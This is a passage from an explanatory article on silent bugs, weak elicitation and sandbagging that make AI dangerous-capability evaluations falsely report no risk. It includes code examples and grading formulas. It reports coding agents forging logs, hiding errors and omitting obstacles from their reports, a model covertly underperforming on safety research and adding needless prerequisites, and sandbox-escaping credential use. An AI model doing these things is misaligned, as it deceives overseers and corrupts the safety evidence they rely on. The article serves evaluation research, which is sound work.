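# Silent bugs that make AI safety experiments report no risk

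## What a false null result is and what depends on it

In AI safety research, a null result is a report that an experiment did not find the effect, capability or behaviour the researchers were looking for. A null result is false when what they were looking for was present but the experiment missed it. Suppose a team gives a language model 40 hacking tasks and the program prints 0 successes. The model may be unable to do any of them. But the program could also print 0, without reporting an error, if the software sent the model 40 empty prompts, or if the model solved a dozen tasks but wrote its answers in a format that the scoring code could not read.

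Those 40 tasks make up a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as a cyberattack or autonomous AI research. The harness is the code that loads the model, gives it tasks and tools, and records what it does. The grader is the code, model or person that marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A transcript is the full record of one attempt, including the model's messages, its tool calls (the commands it sends to other software) and their outputs. Some experiments also examine the model's internals with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) to detect a property such as deception. If the probe never detects that property, the experiment also gives a null result.

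A silent bug is an error in any of this code that lets the program finish without warning and print a plausible number. The empty prompts and the grader that cannot read the answers are both silent bugs. The usual defence is a positive control, a run in which the experimenter knows the effect is present and checks that the experiment detects it. For the hacking tasks, someone could write a correct solution by hand and pass it to the grader. If the grader marks it as a failure, the zero is not evidence of low risk.

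### Four causes of the same zero

Besides bugs, three things can produce a misleading null result: too few trials, weak elicitation (the evaluators did not give the model a fair chance) and sandbagging (the model underperforms on purpose).

A false null result caused by a bug differs from one caused by bad luck because running more attempts may not correct it. Suppose the model would succeed on a share *p* of attempts, and the grader reports a share *s* of those successes, called its sensitivity. If the grader never passes a failed attempt, the expected number of reported successes in *n* attempts is *n* × *p* × *s*. A grader that cannot read any answer has a sensitivity of zero, so the expected number is zero whatever the model can do. Running 4,000 tasks instead of 40 would still give zero, but the result would look more convincing.

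When an experiment has too few trials, by contrast, the equipment works and more attempts help. The chance of seeing no success in 40 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^40, where *p* is the success rate. For a model that succeeds 5% of the time, this is about 13%, so a zero would not be very surprising. The chance of a zero is at least 5% for success rates up to about 7%. A 7% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since fifty attempts would yield at least one success with a probability of about 97%. The number of attempts evaluators allow on each task matters for the same reason. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research evaluation, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

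Weak elicitation can produce a low score even when the code works as intended. The prompt may be poor, the model may lack a tool that any real user would give it, or it may give up early without being told to continue. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. A later project, Naptime, put the same model in new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and 100% when it had several.

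Elicitation can also affect scores more than the choice of model does. On a subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, Anthropic obtained 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The difference between the two evaluators' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable, and the gap between evaluators may have a harmless explanation.

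Barnett and Thiergart conclude from cases like these that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but never an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out a model's full abilities. Applied strictly, this would make every null result nearly useless, but their position on misuse is more moderate. To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators need only be better than the people who might misuse the model at drawing out its abilities, and they can give themselves an advantage, for instance by testing a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that current evaluations achieve it. They see no similar solution for a misaligned model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester had managed to draw out.

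Such a model might also sandbag. To do so only during tests, it would have to detect that it was being tested, and recent models often remark that they might be. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. Both were more likely than other recent Claude models to remark that they might be under test, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

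The same problem affects tests of behaviour, except that the model would have to act well on purpose instead of badly. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a model away from outside systems. Help Net Security reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. That may be a real improvement, or the model may have guessed what the test was for. Claude Opus 5.5 voiced such suspicions less often and had a similar rate, 3.3%, which suggests the improvement is real. This evidence isn't decisive, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

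The distinction between sandbagging and a silent bug is also less clear than the definitions suggest. AI agents now write a lot of research code, and OpenAI's threat modelling for its GPT-6.2 models includes the possibility that a model alters evaluation code or results, which would be sabotage but would look like a silent bug to everyone else.

Someone who sees only "0 of 40" cannot tell these causes apart, because each lowers the same count. Anyone who opens a transcript can see that the prompts are empty, and reading a few of the failed answers reveals a grading error. Weak elicitation becomes apparent when another team gets a higher score from the same model. Too few trials is the only cause that an outside reader can partly check, and only if the developer published the number of attempts. Sandbagging is the hardest to detect, since the transcript of a model that fails on purpose may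 look just like that of one that can't do the task.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, is an example. On OpenAI's own tests for its High level of biological capability, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. SecureBio, which tests models for biological misuse, reported "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change" in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The three used different tasks, which might alone explain the disagreement, but the scores are also consistent with better elicitation by Sequitur, a model that held back on some tests, or a fault in a test harness.

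### What rests on null results

False nulls matter mainly because null results are used outside research papers, to decide which safeguards a model needs. The large developers have each published a safety framework, a policy that names thresholds of dangerous capability and the safeguards a model must have once it reaches them. Developers show that a model is below a threshold in large part by showing that it failed at certain tasks. Barnett and Thiergart identify two premises on which such arguments often rely: that a model which does not demonstrate a capability in evaluations probably cannot cause harm with it, and that evaluators will see weaker, precursor capabilities before the dangerous ones arrive. A false null defeats the first premise directly. It can also defeat the second if it occurs in the evaluation meant to give early warning.

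OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. In its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes how it tested the models, OpenAI rated all three High in cybersecurity but not Critical. It reported that two of them, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but in testing were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks" on hardened targets. That inability is a null result, and it was the difference between a High and a Critical rating.

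A few months later the evidence pointed the other way. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in the model it would release as GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's rule, stricter precautions apply once the tests no longer exclude such capabilities, even without proof that the model has them. This rule is cautious, but it depends on the tests being right. If a bug had turned Astra's successes into failures, OpenAI could have ruled the capabilities out in good faith, and the stricter precautions would not have followed. A bug that inflated the score would have led to safeguards the model did not need. Unneeded safeguards waste money and time, so the developer has a reason to look for the mistake.

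A fuller example is Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2, one of the November 2026 models, did not reach CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, reproduces the evidence. Teams had up to 16 hours to complete a demanding task with the model's help, on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths, and graders scored their written reports. The main finding in favor of safety was that "no report to date has scored higher than 3 out of 10 on feasibility". Anthropic added that the model persistently showed poor judgment, such as overrating how novel a small variation on existing work was.

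Other results from the exercise suggest greater capability. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task in the time available without the model.

Anthropic also disclosed that the teams had significant operational problems, which it attributed to particular product surfaces and tool use and not necessarily to the model's ability. A tool that breaks in the middle of a task can lower a feasibility score just as a gap in the model's knowledge can. These are spurious failures, meaning that they come from the test set-up or another easily fixed obstacle rather than from a limit of the model. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting them, but they make a false null more likely, and readers need an estimate of their effect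 to judge how far 3 out of 10 understates the model's ability.

### Whether the published reports support their conclusions

Critics have argued since 2025 that companies' evaluation reports mostly do not support the safety claims based on them. A developer publishes a score and a verdict without saying what score a dangerous model would have got, so readers can't tell whether the score supports the verdict.

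OpenAI's biology results for o3, a model from April 2025, are a good example. The company reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. On the first, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as approaching saturation, the point at which scores are too close to the top to tell models apart. On the other three, it matched or substantially outperformed the human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and therefore still below the High threshold. That may have been correct, but the four strong results don't show why o3 belonged just below the threshold rather than just above it, and OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its conclusion.

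This fault is different from a silent bug, and a report can have both. To rule out a capability, a developer needs to establish that any model with the capability would score above *T*, and that this model really does score below *T*. The o3 report supported the first claim only weakly, whereas a broken grader removes the support for the second, however carefully the developer has justified *T*. Even when a null result is sound, how much it should lower the estimated risk depends on how likely the experiment was to detect the capability if the model had it.

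Some of this has improved. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorts the evaluations by the threshold they relate to, with separate headings for High and Critical biological capabilities, and puts the rest under "additional informational assessments". A reader can now at least see which results the decision is supposed to be based on. OpenAI also marks some tests as exploratory. One is Bio-Probe, which Turner (2026) quotes at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. It asks a model to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, and it draws on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The exploratory label is useful because a low score on such a small set would be weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

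Outside testing has become more informative too. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. It tested several configurations, including an unreleased variant with no model-level or system-level biological safeguards. Testing a variant without safeguards removes one common source of false nulls, in which the model refuses a dangerous question and a grader that checks only for correct answers counts the refusal as ignorance. SecureBio also published its methods and limitations in a separate technical report.

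This step is still missing in some places. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but he asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and he is not convinced that the method will catch a dangerous model in advance. On AI research, he rejects Anthropic's conclusion that the model did not trigger its second autonomy threat model. He cites METR's estimate, published a few days earlier, that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

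## Did the intended model and the attempts actually run?

Before anyone examines how an experiment graded the answers, they should check that the right model gave them and that each attempt ran to its end. If either check fails, there may have been no successes for the grader to find.

### A backdoor test without the backdoor

In a constructed example, a team trains a backdoor into an open-weight language model, so that it adds a code word to its answer whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. The team then gives the model safety training and wants to know whether the backdoor survived. To save space, the training job stores only an adapter, a small file of extra weights, instead of a full copy of the model. The backdoor exists only in this file, which the evaluation script has to load on top of the unmodified base model.

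The training job saves the adapter in a folder called `adapter_final`, but the evaluation script looks for it in `final`. An AI coding agent wrote the loading function:

```python
def load_model(base, adapter_path):
    model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(base)
    try:
        model = PeftModel.from_pretrained(model, adapter_path)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("adapter not loaded, continuing")
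    return model
```

The folder does not exist, so the line after `try` raises an error. The `except` block catches errors of every kind, writes a warning and lets the function return the base model. The script then sends 200 prompts that contain the phrase. The base model has no backdoor, so it answers them all normally, and the log looks like this:

```
INFO     base model loaded: example-8b
WARNING  adapter not loaded, continuing
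INFO     prompts: 200   answers: 200   empty: 0
INFO     backdoor triggered: 0/200
```

The second line shows the fault, but it is easy to miss because many scripts show errors and hide warnings, or print thousands of lines between the warning and the score. Reading the answers wouldn't help much here, because a base model and a model whose backdoor was removed by safety training would both answer normally. The number of prompts also makes the result look strong. From 0 triggers in 200, a reader can calculate with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.5%, but this is the rate for the base model and not for the model the team meant to test.

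The obvious repair is to delete the exception handler, so that a missing adapter stops the program. This isn't quite enough, because an adapter can load and still do nothing. In LoRA, a common type of adapter, the change to each weight matrix is the product of two smaller matrices, one of which normally starts at zero. If the weight names in the file don't match those in the model, the software may leave both matrices at their starting values. Their product is then zero, and the model behaves exactly like the base model. A better check compares the model's outputs with the adapter switched on and off:

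```python
with torch.no_grad():
    on = model(**test_input).logits
    with model.disable_adapter():
        off = model(**test_input).logits
assert not torch.allclose(on, off), "adapter has no effect"
```

The last line stops the program if the two sets of outputs match. An adapter from last week's experiment would still pass this check, so the training job should also record a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents) of the file it saved, and the evaluation script should compare it with the hash of the file it loads. Even the right adapter may never have contained a working backdoor, which the team can rule out with a positive control, such as the model from before safety training.

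Researchers who reach a model through a company's API cannot inspect its weights and have to rely on the model name returned with each response. The name they request may be an alias that the company points to a newer version during the experiment. Their own harness may also switch to a different model when the first is unavailable. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that the researchers rotated calls among Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 when preparing their data, fell back on GLM-5.2 during outages, and did not record which model wrote each task specification. This probably did little harm, since the models were helping to prepare a coding benchmark and were not being tested for safety. In a dangerous-capability evaluation the same gap would be serious, because if a weaker model answered during an outage, nobody could later separate its failures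 from those of the model under test. Saving the returned model name with every answer takes almost no effort.

### Attempts that fail before grading

Even when the right model is running, single attempts can break. Five faults are common, and each leaves a recognisable sign in the records.

The simplest bug is an API error that the harness turns into an empty answer, which the grader then marks as a failure. Any harness that sends thousands of requests will run into rate limits, dropped connections and overloaded servers. Even a low error rate matters when an agent needs many requests to finish one task. If each request has a 1% chance of failing and a run takes 50 requests, about 40% of runs will contain at least one failed request. Whether a failed request ruins the run depends on whether the harness retries it. The sign of this bug is a group of answers with zero output tokens (the pieces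 of text a model writes). These answers often come back unusually fast and cluster in time instead of on the hardest tasks. Blocks by a provider's content filter are an exception because they fall mostly on the most dangerous prompts, the ones the evaluation is about.

Malformed tool calls are harder to classify. A model has to write each tool command in a format the harness can parse, and a small deviation may make the harness reject the command or crash. In METR's preliminary evaluation of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the agent sometimes filled its output with long stretches of whitespace. This was usually harmless, but inside a tool call it could end the run. METR counted the failure as spurious because simple error handling in the harness would have dealt with it. On another occasion, the agent sent a shell command to the Python tool and then corrected itself. A few rejected calls are therefore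 normal. The warning signs are a transcript that stops right after a rejected call, an agent that repeats the same rejected call until its budget runs out, or one model with far more rejections than others in the same harness.

A wrong chat template affects every attempt. Chat models learn from text in which special markers show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins, and different model families use different markers. If the harness uses another family's markers or omits markers entirely, the model receives text unlike its chat training data. It may continue the user's question instead of answering it, write both sides of a conversation, or keep going until it reaches the length limit. More often it answers, but less well, which is harder to notice. Stray markers in the answers are one sign of a wrong template. Another is a score well below the published one on an ordinary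 benchmark, which takes little compute to run before the main evaluation. A wrong template can also keep a backdoor from triggering, because a model that learned to react to a phrase at the start of a user's message may not react if the harness puts other text before it.

Output can also stop too early. Most harnesses limit the number of tokens a model may write, and a model that reasons at length can reach the limit before it gives an answer. The grader then finds no final answer and marks a failure. The API usually returns a stop reason showing that the model hit the limit, and a chart of output lengths has a spike at the limit. A harness can also remove the task instructions when it cuts a long prompt to fit. METR's agent program for GPT-4o avoided this. It shortened long tool outputs and removed the middle of the transcript when that grew too long, but always kept the task instructions,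 the first few actions and the most recent ones.

Time limits are the last of the five. If the model's server is busy, an attempt can spend most of its allotted time waiting, and many harnesses record a timed-out attempt as a failed one. The sign is a cluster of runs that last exactly as long as the limit, with transcripts that break off in the middle of a command. If timeouts increase when more attempts run in parallel, the cause is probably the servers rather than the model. Time limits can also cut off successes more often than failures, since an agent that is making progress on an attack may need longer than one that gives up.

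Evaluators then have to decide what to do with the broken attempts. METR ran GPT-4o ten times on each of 77 tasks and left out the runs that ended in errors unrelated to the agent, which were under 3% of the total. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent systems on 150 tasks with a 600-second limit. They reported 1,030 valid runs out of 1,050 possible ones, so about 2% are missing. Leaving out broken runs is better than counting them as failures, but it assumes that they would have gone like the rest, which is doubtful when a content filter or a time limit determined which runs broke.

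Missing attempts weaken a null result more than a positive one. Suppose the team in the constructed example has fixed the adapter and runs the test again. Of 200 attempts, 171 return complete answers, 14 return empty ones, 9 stop at the length limit and 6 time out. If none of the 171 complete answers contains the code word, any of the 29 lost attempts could still have produced it, so the share of the 200 prompts that would set off the backdoor lies between 0 and 14.5%. If 60 of the 171 contained the code word, the share would lie between 30% and 44.5%, and the team could conclude that the backdoor survived regardless of the other 29. Reporting "0 of 171, with 29 attempts lost" instead of "0 of 200" lets readers calculate this range. The best remedy is to rerun the lost attempts.

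### How METR separates spurious failures from real ones

Counting empty or truncated answers catches only the faults somebody thought to count. The alternative is to read the failed attempts and decide why each one failed. METR did this for GPT-4o, and the results show how much a raw failure count can mislead, though the model is now long out of date.

Trained annotators reviewed 152 failed runs and picked out the most important mistake in each. METR then labeled each mistake "real", "spurious" or "tradeoff". Real mistakes suggested a limit of the model. Spurious mistakes looked fairly easy to fix in a way that would help on any task, for example by further training or a better harness. Tradeoff mistakes had a fix that would suit the task at hand but might make the agent worse at others.

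| METR's classification of GPT-4o's failed runs | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 78 | 51% |
| Real | 68 | 45% |
| Tradeoff | 6 | 4% |

In a typical case, the agent gave up too soon on one of the easiest tasks, finding the word behind a cryptographic hash. It wrote a script to try letter combinations, ran it once and then submitted "fence", apparently at random. A failure like this is very little evidence about whether the model could have found the word.

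The annotators were looking for mistakes by the agent, so most of the 78 are probably cases of weak elicitation. The 51% therefore doesn't show how common silent bugs are. The figure of under 3% for runs with unrelated errors doesn't show this either, because it covers only errors that someone recognised. If a tool had quietly returned the wrong file, the run would have counted as an ordinary failure.

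METR also tested whether removing a spurious mistake would turn failures into successes. It chose ten failed runs, from five tasks, in which the agent had suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. The researchers went back to the point of the mistake, had the model generate several alternative actions, and continued with the first one that did not repeat the mistake. Four of the ten runs then succeeded. Three of the other six failed because the agent got stuck repeating itself, which may also be fixable. The sample is very small (the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 12% to 74%), and METR took the runs from tasks where it already expected spurious failures. The experiment shows that some of these failures happened even though the model had the ability to succeed, but we can't estimate what share from it.

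For o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released later in 2024, commentators said that about 70% of failures were spurious, and some concluded that the model could easily score much higher. A METR researcher replied that METR's definition of "spurious" was rather broad and included many problems that small changes to the harness would not solve. Based on experiments with earlier models, he estimated that a small effort could fix about half of the spurious failures. If that holds for both models, easily fixed obstacles explain about a quarter of GPT-4o's failures and about a third of o1's. These numbers are rough, but even a quarter is a lot if the whole case for a model's safety is that it failed. The researcher also said that a few days of work by METR's staff had substantially improved o1-preview, an earlier version, as an agent.

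An evaluator who finds a spurious failure can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake and let the agent continue, or count the run as a success. The last option takes the least work and suits a test meant to rule out a capability, since such a test should err towards a high score. All three give the evaluator some discretion, so it's reasonable to be suspicious if removing or repeating runs lowers the score. Low scores on tasks that should be easy are another reason to check the harness, because a real limit of the model would normally show up first on hard tasks.

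### Why coding agents tend to write this kind of bug

AI coding agents often write exception handlers like the one in the constructed example. In most software, it is convenient for a program to keep running after a small failure. For example, a shop's website should still load if one picture is missing. In an experiment, this is dangerous because the program still prints a number that no longer measures anything.

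Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, suggests that training may teach these models to avoid visible failure, because human raters tend to penalise a program that crashes more heavily than one that finishes with a wrong or degraded result. His example is a function that tries to save data and returns "ok" even if the save fails. Tests run only under normal conditions won't reveal the problem.

To test whether AI-written code conceals failures more often than human code, Parris wrote 15 checks, built a scanner that automates 13 of them, and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 human files matched for language and size. The scanner found 0.435 high-severity problems per file in the AI code and 0.242 in the human code. For exception handling, the category closest to the adapter example, it counted 263 failures in the AI code and 185 in the human code. In Python, the language of most AI research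 code, the rates were 0.293 per file for AI code and 0.129 for human code.

I would not lean heavily on these ratios.

 

Parris works alone, built the scanner himself, and set its severity ratings by rule of thumb. Agents may also write more exception handlers of every kind, including harmless ones. The Python gap is the least certain. In his smaller pilot, with 100 Python files on each side, the AI and human rates were almost equal, at 0.11 and 0.12. In the larger study, the human rate hardly moved while the AI rate nearly tripled. The gap therefore appeared because the sample of AI files changed, and another sample might change it again. A few bad files can also have a large effect. In the pilot, one human file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in human TypeScript code. Parris also didn't test the explanation about training, but he proposes doing so by comparing models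 before and after training on human feedback.

Reports from users show that agents do mask errors in practice. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues from the public GitHub pages of 13 AI coding models and tools. Three language models narrowed these down to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as real safety failures in everyday use. An incident could fall into several categories:

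| What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Claimed to have done something without evidence that it had | 86 |
| Forged evidence, such as a fake terminal log | 53 |
| Presented unverified or flawed work as reliable | 50 |
| Hid an error or failing test instead of fixing the cause | 13 |

In one of the 13 cases of hidden errors, an agent dealt with a type error by commenting out the validation code that had raised it. The 13 cases probably undercount hidden errors, because users can't report the ones they never discover on GitHub. The counts also can't give a rate, since nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. Over 65% of the incidents arose during bug fixing and set-up or configuration, which are most of the work experimenters do to get a new harness running.

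Ordinary software tests may miss the fault because they rarely trigger it. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 Java and Python code contributions by five coding agents and measured which added lines the tests ran. Tests covered error-handling code poorly in both languages. In the adapter example, a test with a valid path would pass without reaching the `except` block.

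Asking another AI to check the code isn't a dependable substitute. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* gave agents chains of twenty requests taken from the histories of real software projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests in isolation finished only about half of the chains, mainly because they did not notice their own mistakes and built on them. Agents asked to review work could barely tell whether it was correct. Bai and colleagues similarly found that AI reviewers did not stop patches that passed the tests but contained security flaws, though their study used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, and looked at a different kind of fault.

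Newer models may be much better at finding such bugs when someone tells them that an experiment has failed. In one of OpenAI's tests of AI self-improvement, a model receives the code and logs of a failed research experiment and has to identify the cause. Silent bugs are harder to find because nobody knows that the experiment has failed.

### What agents leave out of their reports

A researcher who has an agent build and run an experiment often reads only the agent's summary. If the summary mentions that the adapter did not load, the bug is no longer silent. OpenAI states in the GPT-6.2 system card, in a passage Mowshowitz reproduces, that both GPT-6.2 models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. The passage doesn't give the size of the difference, so omissions could still be rare, but an omitted obstacle may be the reason an experiment found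 no risk.

GPT-6.1 Astra, the model between these two, had a related problem. OpenAI shelved it in September 2026, and *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that one of the areas where it fell short was how it described its work to users.

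GPT-6 Astra itself sometimes did the reverse and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. OpenAI's researchers noticed this on safety and alignment tasks, where the model also added unnecessary prerequisites and abandoned solutions that worked. They ran an experiment to investigate, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI gave Astra coding tasks that differed only in their framing, and scored the work against requirements that the model could not see. Astra met about 16% of the requirements when the task appeared to be capabilities research, and about 10% when it appeared to be safety research.

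This doesn't establish that the model was sabotaging safety research on purpose. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says there is no evidence that the model underperformed strategically. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model finds such tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Either way, the practical effect for the person running the experiment is much the same. In most of these sessions the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitoring systems did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

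Instructing the agent to be careful may not protect against silent bugs. When OpenAI's researchers added such an instruction, the gap between the two framings grew by half. It is safer to have the harness record the model name, the adapter hash and the number of lost attempts, and to read those records instead of relying on the agent's account.

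## Does the grader recognise a success?

Even when the right model makes a complete attempt and succeeds, the success is not counted if the grader does not recognise it. Programmers usually write graders to record a failure unless they find something specific, so an answer the programmer did not foresee normally lowers the score.

### How "fail" becomes the default

Suppose a model has to find a number on a server and end its reply with it. The correct number is 1204, and the grader looks like this:

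```python
def grade(reply, expected):
    passed = False
    match = re.search(r"ANSWER: (\d+)$", reply)
    if match and match.group(1) == expected:
        passed = True
    return passed
```

The reply "ANSWER: 1204" passes. "ANSWER: 1204." fails because of the full stop, "ANSWER: 1,204" because of the comma, and "Answer: 1204" because of the lower-case letters. A reply with a polite sentence after the number fails too. None of these failures causes an error message, and in the final score they look the same as wrong answers.

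Starting from "fail" makes sense in most software. A login page should keep people out unless the password matches. In a capability test, it turns every gap in the grader into evidence that the model is incapable. A better version accepts more forms and reports separately what it could not read:

```python
def grade(reply, expected):
    match = re.search(r"ANSWER:\W*([\d,]+)", reply, re.IGNORECASE)
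    if match is None:
        return "unreadable"
    number = match.group(1).replace(",", "")
    return "pass" if number == expected else "fail"
```

A person can then look at the unreadable replies, or the evaluator can treat them like lost attempts and report a range.

If a language model does the grading, code still has to parse its verdict. Code that checks whether the verdict equals "yes" will count "Yes, this works" as a no. It will also count a refusal, or an empty reply after an API error, as a no. The model may refuse when the text it has to grade is about a pathogen or a cyberattack.

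Even when the code reads every verdict correctly, the score depends on the judge. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a benchmark on laboratory protocols, had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 tasks that GPT-5.6 Terra had already graded, with the same instructions. The two judges gave the same grade 81.2% of the time and almost never differed by more than one level, but the average score still rose from 0.414 to 0.471. Opus 5's own answers gained most, rising from 0.550 to 0.656. Opus 5 may have favoured its own answers, or the more lenient judge may have helped good answers more. If a developer had set a threshold of 0.6, the same answers would have put Opus 5 below it with GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge and above it with Opus 5 as the judge.

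Tests written in code can fail correct answers because of how data is stored. Python distinguishes a tuple, written `(2, 3)`, from a list, written `[2, 3]`, but the file format JSON has only lists. A program that saves a tuple as JSON and loads it again gets a list, and Python treats the two as unequal. In *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of benchmarks built by AI agents, Claude Opus 4.7 made this mistake in its expected outputs and had to debug its own benchmark.

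Its scoring code also cached verdicts by task and model name. This saves money, but an evaluator who fixes a broken task and collects new answers may still get the old failures, because the code finds a stored verdict and never grades the new answer. Storing verdicts under a hash of the answer and the grading code would prevent this.

Sometimes the model is at fault when a grader rejects its answer for the wrong format. In *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark in computational biology, the instructions specified the column names for the output file. Opus 5 used other names on one task, so the grader treated the columns as missing, and it broke the format rules on two more. It came seventh overall with a score of 0.406. Without those three tasks, it would have come second with 0.455, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol. These were real mistakes, since most other models followed the instructions, but they are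 little evidence of whether Opus 5 can do the biology. Someone who wanted to misuse its results could rename the columns in a minute.

Safety benchmarks have had the same problem. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a study of six models, almost reported a spurious gap of 48 percentage points on one benchmark because of a bug in the pattern that extracted multiple-choice answers. The scores looked normal, and only a manual comparison of replies and scores exposed the bug. The study also describes a joint exercise in late 2024 in which the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes ran one mathematics benchmark on the same model. They got three different results, which they traced to differences in output parsing and token limits.

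### What the score measures when the grader makes mistakes

As before, *p* is the true success rate and *s* is the grader's sensitivity. Let *c* be the share of real failures that the grader marks as failures. The grader reports a success in two situations: it recognises a real one, which happens in a share *s* × *p* of attempts, or it passes a failed attempt by mistake, which happens in a share (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*). The observed success rate *q* is the sum:

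*q* = *s* · *p* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)

If the grader never passes a failed attempt, *c* is 1 and the second term disappears. For a model that really succeeds 30% of the time, the formula then gives:

| Sensitivity *s* | Calculation | Observed rate *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 0.30 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.30 | 15% |
| 0 | 0 × 0.30 | 0% |

The error in the middle row is the hardest to notice, because 15% looks like an ordinary result for a mediocre model, while a score of zero might make someone suspicious. A score above zero also doesn't prove that the grader recognises successes. With *s* = 0 and *c* = 0.9, the same model would score 7%, and all the reported successes would actually be failures.

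A zero also rules out less when the grader's sensitivity is low. With a perfect grader, a zero in 40 attempts is consistent with success rates up to about 7%. For an imperfect grader, this limit has to be divided by the sensitivity, *s*. It rises to about 14% if the grader misses half of all successes, and to 72% at a sensitivity of 0.1, which makes the result almost worthless.

This calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes are random, and often they aren't. A test that requires a particular function name will reject every solution that uses another name, however often the model tries. Sensitivity may therefore be 1 on most tasks and 0 on a few. If those few are the most dangerous tasks, the average sensitivity will overstate how good the grader is.

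Rearranging the formula shows how strongly the score responds to the model's real ability:

*q* = (1 − *c*) + (*s* + *c* − 1) · *p*

The factor in front of *p* is called Youden's *J*. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* measured it for AI models that reviewed coding work. GPT-6 Astra accepted 40.4% of the wrong work and rejected 58.4% of the correct work, which gives a *J* of about 0.01. With Astra as the grader, a model would score about 40% if it failed every task and about 42% if it solved them all. Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher *J*, 0.15, but it accepted 77% of the wrong work, so the scores it gave could only range from 77% to 92%.

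A judge like Astra would produce the null result "no difference between the two models", rather than zero successes, even if one model were far more capable. A judge that can compare each attempt with a reference answer probably has an easier task than these reviewers had, but anyone who relies on a model judge should still measure *s* and *c* on attempts with known outcomes. They can then solve the formula for *p* to correct the score, unless *J* is close to zero.

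### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95% with the same model

In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data of a published paper and must answer questions about the results. At its hardest level, the agent has to install the software, run the code and find the answers in the output. The Princeton researchers who built it took 45 tasks from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, and ran each one three times by hand.

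In November 2025 they tested Claude Opus 4.5 with their own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and reported a score of 42%. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it scored 78%. He also noticed that the grader was rejecting correct answers. After the Princeton team had checked these by hand, the score rose to 95%, and on 3 December Sayash Kapoor announced the result in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The exact percentages on the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, give the number of tasks:

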